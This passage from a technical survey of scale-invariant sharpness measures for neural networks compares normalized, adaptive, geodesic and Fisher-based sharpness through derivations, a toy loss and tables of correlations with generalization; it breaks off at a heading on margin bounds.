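where hᵢⱼ is the second derivative of the loss in Wᵢⱼ. If row i grows by a factor α, σᵢ can grow by α too, and both terms keep their values. The same holds for columns, so the measure is invariant to the free scale of each batch-normalized neuron and to the ReLU rescaling of single neurons. Tsuzuku and colleagues do not give each weight its own variance, because the constant in the bound would then grow with the number of weights.

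Yi and colleagues designed BN-sharpness for networks in which only some of the weights feed batch normalization. It is the largest value, over directions v, of

r^(−1/p) · ( ∫ |(L(w + tv) − L(w))/r|ᵖ dt )^(1/p), with t running from −r to r

For each batch-normalized neuron, the matching part of v must have the same length as the neuron's weight vector, and the part for all remaining parameters together must have length 1. The integral is taken along a single line, so it takes little enough computation to serve as a penalty during training. Yi and colleagues report that this penalty improved on plain SGD with large batches on the CIFAR image datasets.

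BN-sharpness cancels the scale of every batch-normalized neuron, but it handles all other parameters the same way raw sharpness does. In a fully normalized ReLU network, these include the gains and shifts, which are jointly scale-invariant. Multiplying them all by 10 can therefore change BN-sharpness without changing the function.

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, start from the features of a network instead. Pick one layer with weight matrix W and let φ(x) be its input, so that the layer computes Wφ(x). For any square matrix A,

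(W + WA)φ(x) = W(φ(x) + Aφ(x))

so changing the weights by WA has the same effect as changing the features by Aφ(x). A perturbation proportional to the weights is thus a perturbation proportional to the features. Averaging the rise in loss over random rotations and reflections A, scaled down by a small factor s, gives s²κ/(2m) at a minimum, to leading order. Here m is the number of features and

κ = Σᵢⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ tr Hᵢⱼ

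where wᵢ is row i of W, and Hᵢⱼ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to rows i and j. They call κ relative flatness, although a large value means a sharp minimum.

This derivation connects κ to generalization if the training features represent the data distribution well and small changes to the features do not change the correct label. Petzka and colleagues tested the second condition by varying the distance between the classes in synthetic data, using 100 datasets of 500 points at each distance. When the classes were so close that labels were no longer locally constant, κ did not correlate with the generalization gap, the difference between test and training loss.

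Relative flatness is invariant to rescaling the chosen layer or any of its rows. It changes if one input feature is multiplied by α and the matching column of W is divided by α. To prevent this, Petzka and colleagues first divide each feature by its variance over the training sample. But the divisor has to be the standard deviation, which scales by α like the feature, whereas the variance scales by α².

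Kwon and colleagues' adaptive sharpness is the worst-case rise

max L(w + δ) − L(w) over all δ with ‖D(w)⁻¹δ‖ ≤ r

In the elementwise version, D(w) contains the absolute value of each weight, so each weight may move in proportion to its size. At a minimum, for a small radius r, the worst-case rise in loss is approximately r²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of DHD, and the average rise under noise scaled in the same way is about (r²/2) Σ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ. Andriushchenko and colleagues derive both approximations and prove that the elementwise version is invariant to every rescaling of individual weights that preserves the function. These rescalings include the ones allowed by batch normalization, layer normalization and ReLU.

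Kwon and colleagues also define a filter-wise version, which scales the perturbation of each weight in a convolutional filter by the norm of that filter. They present it as satisfying their condition, but it cancels only the rescaling of a whole filter. If the weights on one input channel shrink by a factor of α to compensate for scaling up the preceding neuron, the filter's norm does not shrink by the same factor, and the measure changes.

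### A weight that happens to be zero

Each of these measures is constant along the ray (ρ, 0) of the toy loss, but the constant is not the same for all of them. The toy loss is also half the mean squared error of one batch-normalized neuron that learns to copy the first of its two inputs, which are uncorrelated and have mean zero and unit variance. W is then a 1 × 2 matrix. Matrix-normalized sharpness is √(ρ² · 1/ρ²) = 1, and relative flatness is ‖w‖² tr H = 1.

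Elementwise adaptive sharpness is zero. The loss rises only in the direction of the second weight, which is zero and so cannot be perturbed. With the second weight fixed at zero, perturbing the first changes only the length of w, for r < 1. Normalized sharpness is also zero, because with only one row the column scales give each weight its own variance.

Rotating the two inputs by 45 degrees puts the same solution at (ρ/√2, ρ/√2). The perturbation can then change both weights, and the largest eigenvalue of DHD is ½ instead of 0. For a rotation by an angle φ, this eigenvalue is ½ sin²(2φ), while the product ‖w‖²λ₁ is 1 at every angle. So the elementwise version removes the dependence on ρ but adds a dependence on the axes used to write the weights.

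In practice, Kwon and colleagues add a small constant η to every diagonal entry of D for numerical stability, and set it to 0.01 in their image experiments. This lets the zero weight move, but the dependence on ρ returns because the largest eigenvalue of DHD at (ρ, 0) becomes η²/ρ². With η = 0.01, the eigenvalue falls from 0.01 at ρ = 0.1 to 0.000001 at ρ = 10, the same factor of 10,000 as for raw curvature. The constant hardly affects weights much larger than η, but trained networks usually contain many weights near zero.

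Rotating an attention head's queries and keys together mixes large and small weights, so it changes elementwise sharpness, which depends on the choice of axes. Relative flatness of the query matrix W doesn't change, even after multiplying W by any invertible matrix M and adjusting the keys to compensate. The perturbation WA becomes MWA, which raises the loss by the same amount. Geodesic sharpness handles such symmetries more generally by measuring distance after removing them.

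The table lists which changes leave each measure constant, assuming that the change itself preserves the function.

| Measure | Factor on a whole matrix | Factor on one normalized neuron | ReLU rescaling of one neuron | Invertible matrix on queries, undone in keys | Toy loss at (ρ, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-normalized sharpness | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| Normalized sharpness | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
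| BN-sharpness, p = 2 | Yes, before batch normalization | Yes | No | No | about 0.32r |
| Relative flatness of one layer | Yes | Yes | Yes, with standardized features | Yes | 1 |
| Elementwise adaptive sharpness, η = 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |

### The scale of the logits

The scale of a classifier's last layer also affects sharpness. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its last layer by a factor above 1 makes all its predictions more confident without changing the predicted classes. As the factor grows, the cross-entropy loss and its curvature both fall toward zero. This rescaling changes the logits, so it is not a symmetry of the network, and none of the constructions above removes its effect.

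A two-class classifier with one weight w > 0 shows the size of the effect. On an example with input 1, its loss is log(1 + e⁻ʷ), and the loss's curvature times w² is w²e⁻ʷ/(1 + e⁻ʷ)². This is 0.42 at w = 2 and 0.0045 at w = 10. The classifier makes the same decisions at both values, but its average-case adaptive sharpness is about 90 times lower at w = 10.

Tsuzuku and colleagues correct for this by dividing the logits for each input by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss. This in effect adds a normalization layer at the end of the network, which makes the last layer scale-invariant if it has no bias. Measures that cancel scale factors then also cancel the last layer's scale factor.

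Normalizing the logits changes the loss whose sharpness is being measured. With ten classes, the normalized loss can't fall below about 0.28, and weights that minimize the ordinary loss don't necessarily minimize the normalized one. Away from a minimum, sharpness under small worst-case perturbations mostly measures the gradient. The correction fails completely with two classes, because the two normalized logits always differ by exactly 2. The loss is therefore constant until a prediction flips, and its curvature is zero for every classifier.

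### Early tests on small networks

Tsuzuku and colleagues trained small image classifiers on data in which a random share of the labels, from none to all, was wrong. They trained 100 networks for each of four combinations of architecture and dataset. For the largest, a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the correlation with the generalization gap was 0.71 for the raw trace and 0.91 for normalized sharpness. However, they computed the raw trace with ordinary cross-entropy and normalized sharpness with normalized logits, so the higher correlation may come partly from the change of loss. Telling memorized labels from real ones is also easier than ranking networks trained on the same correct labels.

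Petzka and colleagues collected 110 minima of LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 by varying the initialization, learning rate, batch size and optimizer. Relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than did the Hessian trace, the weight norm, the Fisher–Rao norm and one other measure. The Fisher–Rao norm, which is also invariant to rescaling, had the weakest correlation.

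Kwon and colleagues varied batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout, and used Kendall's τ to compare sharpness with the generalization gap. Here τ is the share of pairs of networks in which the sharper network has the larger gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap. It was 0.17 for raw worst-case sharpness and 0.64 for adaptive sharpness when they measured perturbations by Euclidean length, and 0.26 and 0.62 when they limited the largest change in any single weight.

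Most of the improvement came from networks that differed only in weight decay. Among these, τ rose from −0.30 to 0.53 with Euclidean length and from −0.47 to 0.66 with the other limit. This fits with how weight decay tends to raise raw curvature by shortening scale-invariant weights. Among networks that differed only in learning rate, adaptive sharpness barely improved τ, from 0.56 to 0.58 with Euclidean length. A higher learning rate tends to lengthen scale-invariant weights, which lowers raw curvature, so if it also improves generalization, this artefact strengthens the raw correlation.

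Kwon and colleagues also turned their measure into a training method, ASAM, a version of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SAM updates the weights using the gradient at a nearby point of higher loss. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 75.8% accuracy with SGD, 76.4% with SAM and 76.6% with ASAM. These gains are weak evidence that adaptive sharpness is a good way to compare finished networks, because a measure can be useful in training without being useful for that comparison.

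### The test by Andriushchenko and colleagues

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, which went beyond small convolutional networks. They distinguished the strong hypothesis that sharpness correlates highly with generalization from the weak hypothesis that the flattest models generalize well, even if some sharp ones do too. They compared only models with the same architecture and training set, and measured sharpness on the same training points without augmentation. They mostly used test error as the outcome, and found similar results for the generalization gap.

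The models came from several sources:

- 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet with different augmentation, weight decay, dropout and stochastic depth (randomly skipping layers), with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%
- vision transformers pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet
- 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, of which 71 were fine-tuned on ImageNet with random hyperparameters and one was the base model
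- 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another
- 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, of which they kept those with at most 1% training error

If flatter models generalized better, τ between sharpness and test error would be clearly positive. The table shows the range of τ across the tested radii for elementwise adaptive sharpness with a limit on each weight's relative change.

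| Models | Worst case, normalized logits | Worst case, ordinary logits | Average, normalized logits | Average, ordinary logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet from scratch | −0.11 to 0.09 | −0.42 to −0.34 | 0.42 to 0.46 | −0.55 to 0.13 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | −0.49 to −0.45 | −0.13 to −0.10 | −0.25 to −0.11 | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| CLIP | −0.08 to 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.20 | −0.21 to −0.03 | 0.06 to 0.19 |
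| BERT | −0.09 to 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.04 | −0.37 to 0.01 | −0.34 to 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | −0.04 to 0.30 | −0.36 to 0.26 | −0.46 to 0.18 | −0.53 to −0.20 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | −0.39 to −0.20 | −0.68 to −0.18 | −0.40 to −0.11 | −0.46 to −0.41 |

The average rise with normalized logits gives the best result on the transformers trained from scratch, but it has the wrong sign on the transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Andriushchenko and colleagues found no support for either hypothesis. When they pooled the two sets of ImageNet transformers, the pretrained models generalized much better despite having higher worst-case sharpness.

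Normalizing the logits or changing the radius sometimes reverses the sign of τ. For the ResNets with ordinary logits, τ for worst-case sharpness was −0.36 at a radius of 0.001 and 0.25 at 0.004. With normalized logits, it fell from 0.30 to −0.04 as the radius grew to 0.008. Anyone using the measure on new networks would have to choose these settings without knowing which would work.

On the ResNets, worst-case raw sharpness, which puts the same absolute limit on the change in every weight, had a τ of 0.29 or 0.30 at all four radii. Both correlations were weak, but raw sharpness predicted test error at least as well as the invariant version did, even though batch normalization makes it depend on the arbitrary scale of the weights.

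Sharpness was often a worse predictor of error on data unlike the training set. For the CLIP models, worst-case τ with ordinary logits was between −0.58 and −0.45 on ImageNet-A, a set of images that are hard to classify, so flatter models tended to make more errors. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate led to flatter solutions but also changed the pretrained features more, and the original features work better on unfamiliar images. The BERT models had nearly equal accuracy on MNLI, but their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on one part of HANS, a test with misleading sentence pairs. Worst-case sharpness did not predict accuracy on HANS, with τ between −0.24 and −0.07 on the three parts tested.

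Sharpness predicted test error in some narrower comparisons. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and the same setting of mixup, which blends pairs of training images, the correlation was strong and positive, but it disappeared when the groups were pooled. Within the groups, adaptive sharpness fell as the learning rate rose, so it still depended on the optimizer even though it cancels the weight scale. This dependence may explain why Kwon and colleagues got better results. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that learning rate, batch size and weight decay all change the amount of noise in SGD, so studies that vary them mostly observe the same trend several times.

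### Why invariance is not enough

Andriushchenko and colleagues also examine the diagonal linear network, which is simple enough to solve. It predicts ⟨x, β⟩ with βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, so multiplying u by α and dividing v by α preserves the function. When the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, the trace of the Hessian at a minimum is Σ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²), which changes with α. Elementwise adaptive sharpness depends only on β. Up to the factor r², its average version is Σβᵢ² and its worst-case version is proportional to the largest βᵢ². With another choice of D, the average version becomes Σ|βᵢ|.

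All three quantities are invariant, but they rank solutions differently. If the true β has few nonzero entries, a small Σ|βᵢ| is a good sign. If its entries are all of similar size, a small maximum is more informative. An invariant measure depends only on the function, but choosing one still requires some knowledge of the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a problem in which 90% of the true entries were zero. The average and worst-case versions could rank the solutions in opposite orders, and even the version suited to sparse problems reached a τ of only about 0.8 with test loss.

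Relative flatness also did badly in a later test. In *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) trained 100 VGG-11 networks on two classes of CIFAR-10, 100 four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, and 100 LeNet networks on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, batch size and initialization. The relative flatness of the last layer correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with the generalization gap, while raw sharpness, computed from the trace of the Hessian, correlated positively. Chen and colleagues infer that training had moved these networks little along their rescaling orbits, in which case an invariant measure has little to correct.

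This contradicts the result of Petzka and colleagues on LeNet5, but the two tests used different networks and methods. Chen and colleagues trained with squared error, used plain SGD throughout and measured only the last layer. Measuring one layer can miss differences elsewhere in the network.

Chen and colleagues propose that sharpness reflects how strongly a network's output reacts to small changes in its input. They prove that elementwise adaptive sharpness is an upper bound on one measure of this sensitivity, up to a constant factor, for networks that fit their training data almost exactly under squared error. Across 181 pretrained vision transformers, models with lower adaptive sharpness tended to be less sensitive, although the MobileViT models and two FastViT models did not fit the pattern. Chen and colleagues found no such relation when they used raw sharpness and an unnormalized sensitivity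 measure. Scaling by the weights therefore helped predict sensitivity to the input, rather than generalization, across very different networks.

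## Sharpness measured after removing the symmetries

Elementwise adaptive sharpness cancels scale factors on individual weights, but it still changes when a symmetry mixes weights, as the invertible matrices in attention do. A more general approach treats each orbit, the set of all weight settings related by the symmetry, as a single point. Any measure defined on the space of these points, called the quotient space, has the same value everywhere on an orbit. The quotient also removes flat directions that come from the representation and not from the predictor, as *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes for small networks.

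### The quotient of the toy loss

Each orbit of the toy loss is a ray from the origin, identified by its angle θ, so the quotient space is a circle. The loss on this circle is 1 − cos θ. Its second derivative at the minimum, θ = 0, is 1 and no longer depends on the norm ρ.

This calculation measures distance by angle, which is a choice. In the raw weights, distance comes from the Euclidean metric. Here a metric is a rule that gives the squared length of any small step dw from any point w, and the Euclidean one is ‖dw‖². Turning the weights by a small angle dθ is a step of length ρ dθ. The same move on the circle therefore has length 0.1 dθ at ρ = 0.1 and 10 dθ at ρ = 10, so the Euclidean metric doesn't define a distance on the circle.

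The metric ‖dw‖²/‖w‖² does. Scaling by α turns w into αw and dw into α dw, and the two factors of α² cancel. In polar coordinates this metric is

(dρ/ρ)² + dθ²

so turning by dθ has length dθ at every ρ. In general, distances on a quotient space make sense only if every symmetry turns a step into another step of the same length.

The term (dρ/ρ)² measures steps along the ray, which are vertical because they follow the orbit, and they don't change the function. Steps perpendicular to the orbit are horizontal, and dθ² measures their squared length. Curvature on the quotient is the curvature along a horizontal step divided by the step's squared length, which here gives ρ² · 1/ρ² = 1. This is spherical sharpness, so for a single scale-invariant group the quotient gives the same measure as multiplying the Hessian by ‖w‖². The quotient becomes useful for larger symmetry groups.

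The quotient is a smooth space only away from exceptional points. On the toy loss, we exclude the origin because scaling doesn't move it. In *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, Wang and Wang (2026) find that the symmetries of the attention heads give a smooth quotient on a generic set of weights for transformers with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) similarly restricts its theorem on transformers to a regular region of the weights.

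### Geodesic sharpness

For attention, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, define geodesic sharpness. They start from any pair of matrices U and V, each with h columns, that affect the function only through the product UVᵀ. For every invertible h × h matrix M, the pair

(UM⁻¹, VMᵀ)

then gives the same function as (U, V). Each attention head has two such pairs, one formed by its query and key matrices and one by its value and output matrices. Low-rank adapters, a common way to fine-tune language models cheaply, have the same symmetry.

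Da Silva and colleagues point out that these symmetries make half of an attention layer's parameters redundant if the layer has a single head as wide as the model. The share is much smaller with many heads because it depends on the width of each head, h, relative to the width of the model. With 12 heads of width 64, the symmetries remove 98,304 of about 2.36 million dimensions, or one in 24.

The next step is to choose a metric that these symmetries preserve. Da Silva and colleagues use two. For a small step (dU, dV), the squared lengths are

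- inverse metric: tr[(UᵀU)⁻¹ dUᵀdU] + tr[(VᵀV)⁻¹ dVᵀdV]
- mixed metric: tr[(VᵀV) dUᵀdU] + tr[(UᵀU) dVᵀdV]

If U has a single column w, the first term of the inverse metric is ‖dw‖²/‖w‖², the metric from the toy loss.

The metric determines which steps are horizontal. When U and V are single numbers u and v, a vertical step increases one by some percentage and decreases the other by the same percentage, leaving uv unchanged to first order. A horizontal step changes both by the same percentage, du/u = dv/v, under either metric. For matrices, the mixed metric gives an explicit formula for removing the vertical part of a step, while the inverse metric requires solving a linear matrix equation.

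From the trained weights, one then follows geodesics, the straightest possible curves under the chosen metric. Geodesic sharpness is the worst-case rise

max L(γ_ξ(1)) − L(γ_ξ(0)) over all horizontal ξ of length at most r

where γ_ξ is the geodesic that starts at the trained weights with velocity ξ. A geodesic that starts out horizontal stays horizontal, so it never wastes distance on moving along the orbit. On the toy loss, these geodesics are circles around the origin. The worst-case rise is 1 − cos r for r up to π, which is 0.122 at r = 0.5 for every ρ.

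Da Silva and colleagues know of no exact formula for the geodesics of attention matrices, so they use the expansion

γ_ξ(1) ≈ γ_ξ(0) + ξ − ½Γ(ξ, ξ)

where Γ describes how the metric changes from point to point. Without the last term, the path is a straight line, and the definition reduces to adaptive sharpness for a suitable metric. The metric Σ dwᵢ²/wᵢ², for example, gives the elementwise version. On the toy loss with r = 0.5, the straight line gives a rise of 0.106 and the second-order path gives 0.132, compared with the exact 0.122. Neither approximation depends on ρ.

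The paper's abstract calls the higher-order terms crucial for recovering a correlation with generalization. But the gradient is zero at an exact minimum, so the correction to the path changes the rise in loss only at order r³, while the rise is of order r². The correction can matter at a large radius or away from a minimum. In the main experiments, geodesic sharpness also differs from adaptive sharpness in its metric and in its restriction to horizontal steps, so the higher correlations don't by themselves show that the curved path is responsible.

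The inverse metric requires UᵀU to be invertible, so da Silva and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity, εI. They report that this does not affect their results if ε is small enough. However, the added term breaks exact invariance. On the toy loss, the curvature becomes 1 + ε/ρ², so with ε = 0.01 it is 2 at ρ = 0.1 and 1.0001 at ρ = 10.

### The symmetries of normalization layers

Da Silva and colleagues list the scaling symmetry of normalization layers as a common network symmetry, but their quotient for transformers removes only the matrix symmetries of attention. They handle the other layers with adaptive sharpness, which cancels scale factors by adjusting the size of the allowed perturbation.

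Inside attention, the two metrics treat normalization differently. Suppose we multiply the gains of the norm before attention by α in a pre-norm transformer without biases, and divide all the matrices applied to its output by α. The function stays the same, and so do lengths under the inverse metric. Under the mixed metric, every term for the query and key matrices contains U twice and V twice, so the squared length of a given relative change in these matrices shrinks by a factor of α⁴. At α = 2, the same radius r therefore allows relative changes four times as large. The mixed metric is also not invariant under query-key normalization, where W_Q can be rescaled alone without changing the function.

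Each channel also has its own gain, so one can multiply a single gain by α and divide the weights that read that channel by α. Elementwise adaptive sharpness cancels this rescaling, but neither attention metric does. Geodesic sharpness therefore accounts for matrix symmetries that elementwise adaptive sharpness misses, but it is no longer invariant to these per-channel scale symmetries.

In current language models with rotary position encoding or query-key normalization, applying most invertible matrices to the queries and keys changes the function. Treating these matrices as symmetries merges different functions into one point, and restricting steps to horizontal directions then excludes perturbations that could raise the loss. A sharpness measure for these models would need to remove a smaller group of symmetries from the query and key matrices. The value and output matrices still have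 the full symmetry.

### Correlations with generalization

Da Silva and colleagues tested the measure on three sets of models and compared it with worst-case adaptive sharpness:

- 50 diagonal linear networks with 200 inputs, trained to a loss of 10⁻⁵ on a regression problem in which 90% of the true coefficients were zero
- the 72 CLIP models that Andriushchenko and colleagues had used, with sharpness measured on 2,048 ImageNet training images in batches of 256
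- 35 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, with sharpness measured on 1,024 training examples in batches of 128

The table gives Kendall's τ between sharpness and the generalization gap, or between sharpness and test loss for the diagonal networks. A positive value means sharper models tend to generalize worse.

| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, inverse metric | Geodesic, mixed metric |
|---|---|---|---|
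| Diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| CLIP on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| BERT on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Geodesic sharpness has the stronger correlation in every row, but that correlation is negative in two of the three. Without ties, a τ of −0.71 means that the sharper model has the smaller gap in about 85% of pairs of CLIP models, so choosing the flattest one would probably not have given a small gap. For BERT, τ = 0.38 means that the flatter model has the smaller gap in 69% of pairs. For 35 independent models, τ would have a standard deviation of about 0.12 if sharpness had no relation to the gap, so 0.38 is unlikely to be chance, while 0.06 is consistent with no relation.

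A plausible explanation for the negative sign in the diagonal networks is that better solutions have some larger coefficients. When the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, sharpness under the inverse metric at a minimum is proportional to the largest squared coefficient, as is worst-case adaptive sharpness. If only a tenth of the true coefficients are nonzero, a network that finds them will have some large coefficients, so it will be sharper than a worse network that spreads the prediction over many inputs with smaller coefficients.

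The CLIP result is harder to explain. Models that fit the fine-tuning data more closely may have larger gaps because their training error is lower, and lower curvature in the cross-entropy loss because their predictions are more confident. Flatter models would then have larger gaps whatever metric one uses. Using the gap rather than test error as the outcome may also matter, since Andriushchenko and colleagues found that worst-case adaptive sharpness correlated only weakly with test error on the same CLIP models.

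Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is of limited use as a predictor until someone can explain the varying sign. They suggest that an explanation needs to take the data into account, since their construction removes only symmetries that hold for every dataset.

### Transforming the metric along with the weights

Another way to define invariant sharpness starts from a change of coordinates. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, consider what happens when one describes the same weights by new numbers. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old ones, and let the matrix G represent the metric. At a minimum, the Hessian H and the metric change in the same way:

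H → J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹ and G → J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹

The product G⁻¹H therefore becomes J(G⁻¹H)J⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues, trace and determinant as G⁻¹H. The Euclidean metric works as well as any other if one transforms it too. People usually leave it out of formulas because its matrix is the identity, and then forget to transform it.

Kristiadi and colleagues show the effect on an estimate of the log marginal likelihood, a Bayesian score for comparing models that includes the log-determinant of the Hessian. The same trained network scored −212.7 in its ordinary weights and −227.1 after they rewrote it with weight normalization. The loss term was −143.4 both times, so the whole difference came from the other terms, which were not transformed to match the new weights.

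This result covers only coordinate changes, and Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries to future work. A coordinate change describes the same weight setting in two ways, whereas a symmetry maps one weight setting to another in the same coordinates. On the toy loss, one could transform the Euclidean metric along with the weights from ρ = 1 to ρ = 10, where it becomes ‖dw‖²/100, and the curvature would still be 1. But someone who receives a network with ρ = 10 has no reason to divide by 100, so they would use ‖dw‖² and get a curvature of 0.01.

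The same distinction limits the reply to Dinh and colleagues in *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023). It objects that they compared the flatness of two parametrizations in one fixed space, when each should have its own, and concludes that curvature should not be invariant under reparametrization. This objection doesn't apply to two points on one orbit, because they already share a parameter space. For symmetries, the metric's formula must give the transformed value when evaluated at the new point. Both ‖dw‖²/‖w‖² and the Fisher information do this.

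### Curvature relative to the Fisher information

The Fisher information matrix is

F = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ]

where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to output y for input x, and the average runs over inputs and over outputs drawn from the model. F measures how fast the predictions change with the weights. For a scale-invariant group it satisfies F(αw) = F(w)/α², the same rule as the Hessian.

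Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, define Riemannian sharpness as tr(F⁻¹H) and use the calculation above to prove that it is invariant. The proof assumes that F is positive definite, but F is never positive definite in a network with scale-invariant weights. Rescaling w doesn't change any prediction, so Fw = 0 and F has no inverse. Kristiadi and colleagues note that F is singular in overparametrized networks generally.

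For the toy loss, we can treat the output as the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1. At the minimum, F is diag(0, 1/ρ²), which equals the Hessian. If we leave out the zero direction, the sharpness is 1 at every ρ.

Under squared error with this Gaussian model, F equals H for any network that fits its training data exactly, not only the one in the example. The trace of F⁻¹H, with the zero directions left out, is then the number of independent directions in which the weights can change the network's outputs on the training data. This number is invariant, but two solutions with the same number get the same sharpness even if the loss curves differently around them. With cross-entropy the two matrices generally differ, so the measure can carry more information.

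The zero direction is also a problem for steps of finite size. Fisher SAM, which *Monge SAM* (2025) describes, replaces the ball in sharpness-aware minimization with the set of all perturbations δ satisfying δᵀFδ ≤ r². On the toy loss at (ρ, 0), this set includes δ = (−2ρ, 0) for every r, because steps along w have zero length under F. That perturbation reverses the output, so the worst-case rise in loss is always 2. Fisher SAM avoids this in training by taking a single gradient-based step instead of searching the whole set.

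### The practical estimate

Computing all of F is infeasible for a large network, so Ahmed and colleagues estimate only its diagonal and use

Σ Hᵢᵢ / (Fᵢᵢ + λ)

where the damping constant λ > 0 prevents division by numbers near zero. They report that this estimate is not exactly invariant. When they rescaled layers without changing the function, the raw trace rose dramatically, and the estimate was much more stable but still moved.

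Their explanation is that rescaling changes the gradients, so the re-estimated Fisher no longer transforms as the proof requires. This can't be right for a rescaling of individual weights, because multiplying weight i by a divides its gradient by a, which divides both Fᵢᵢ and Hᵢᵢ by a² and leaves their ratio unchanged. The error must come from λ, which doesn't scale, and from sampling noise. On the toy loss, the damped estimate is 1/(1 + λρ²), which falls from 0.99 at ρ = 1 to 0.5 at ρ = 10 when λ = 0.01. The diagonal approximation does break invariance under symmetries that mix weights, such as those of attention. Ahmed and colleagues propose using K-FAC, which approximates F by larger blocks, to get exact invariance, but Kristiadi and colleagues note that K-FAC-based methods are invariant only under a restricted class of changes.

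In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, the Fisher matrix often made little difference. They trained a three-layer network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For every MNIST run where they report both numbers, Riemannian sharpness is about 500 times the raw trace, up to rounding, so the two measures rank these networks in almost the same way. A λ much larger than most of the Fisher entries would explain this, but so would a Fisher diagonal with nearly equal entries. Either way, the MNIST results don't support the paper's claim that its measure tracks generalization in ways that raw sharpness does not.

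On MNIST, lower sharpness mostly went with higher accuracy. Raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased sharpness from 388 to 71,656 and lowered test accuracy from 98.5% to 97.7%. On CIFAR-10 the relation broke down:

| Learning rate | Riemannian sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,176,416 | 71.7% |
| 0.01 | 386,314 | 80.7% |
| 0.05 | 148,640 | 74.8% |
| 0.1 | 95,287 | 60.9% |

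The flattest network performed worst. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training at high learning rates and consider the measure reliable only once training has converged. That condition is reasonable, but it means low sharpness alone isn't enough to distinguish a good solution from a failed run.

The paper's theory doesn't settle the question either. The paper describes its bound on the generalization gap as increasing with sharpness, but sharpness is in the denominator of the formula, so the bound decreases as sharpness increases.

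### Does invariance make a measure predictive?

The argument for invariance is that rescaling adds noise to a measure, so removing its effect should strengthen any correlation the measure has with generalization. Da Silva and colleagues found results consistent with this, as the correlation became stronger on all three sets of models. But noise reduction can't explain why the correlation is positive or negative.

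Invariance also does not determine how solutions rank by sharpness. Multiplying an invariant metric by a positive factor c that is constant on each orbit, but may differ between orbits, gives another invariant metric and divides the curvature at each minimum by c. The choice of c can put any set of minima with nonzero curvature in any order, including the reverse of the original. The choice of metric therefore needs a reason beyond invariance. Kristiadi and colleagues make this point about the Fisher information, which people often choose for its invariance even though other metrics are also invariant.

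The two simple metrics for diagonal networks can give different curvatures, even though both measures are invariant to rescaling u and v in each coefficient β = uv. With uncorrelated, equally scaled inputs, a small change dβ in one coefficient has length |dβ|/(√2|β|) under the inverse metric and |dβ|/√2 under the mixed metric. Curvature therefore grows as β² under the inverse metric but is the same for every β under the mixed metric, so only the inverse metric distinguishes solutions with large coefficients from those with small ones.

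Sharpness measures also disagree on trained networks, so which optimizer finds flatter minima depends on the metric. Ahmed and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, reached solutions with lower Riemannian sharpness than SGD but a higher raw trace. Kristiadi and colleagues found Adam's minima much sharper than SGD's when they used a metric built from Adam's step sizes.

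*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm because both are invariant to layer rescaling. Two invariant measures can still rank the same networks differently, so a useful test of a new measure would fix the metric, the radius and the expected sign of the correlation with generalization before looking at the results.

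## Norm-based capacity measures and bounds

A theorem that connects a measure to the test error would be a reason to prefer it over other invariant measures. Statistical learning theory calls such a theorem a generalization bound. It has the form

test error ≤ training error + complexity term

and holds with high probability over the random draw of the n training examples. The complexity term allows for the fact that training chose the function after seeing the examples. Large networks can fit even random labels, so a low training error alone proves little. Norm-based bounds therefore consider only the functions that a network can compute with weights of limited size. With small weights the output changes slowly with the input, which leaves less freedom to give nearby examples very different outputs. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, a bound above 1 is vacuous: true but uninformative.

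### A margin bound and what rescaling does to it

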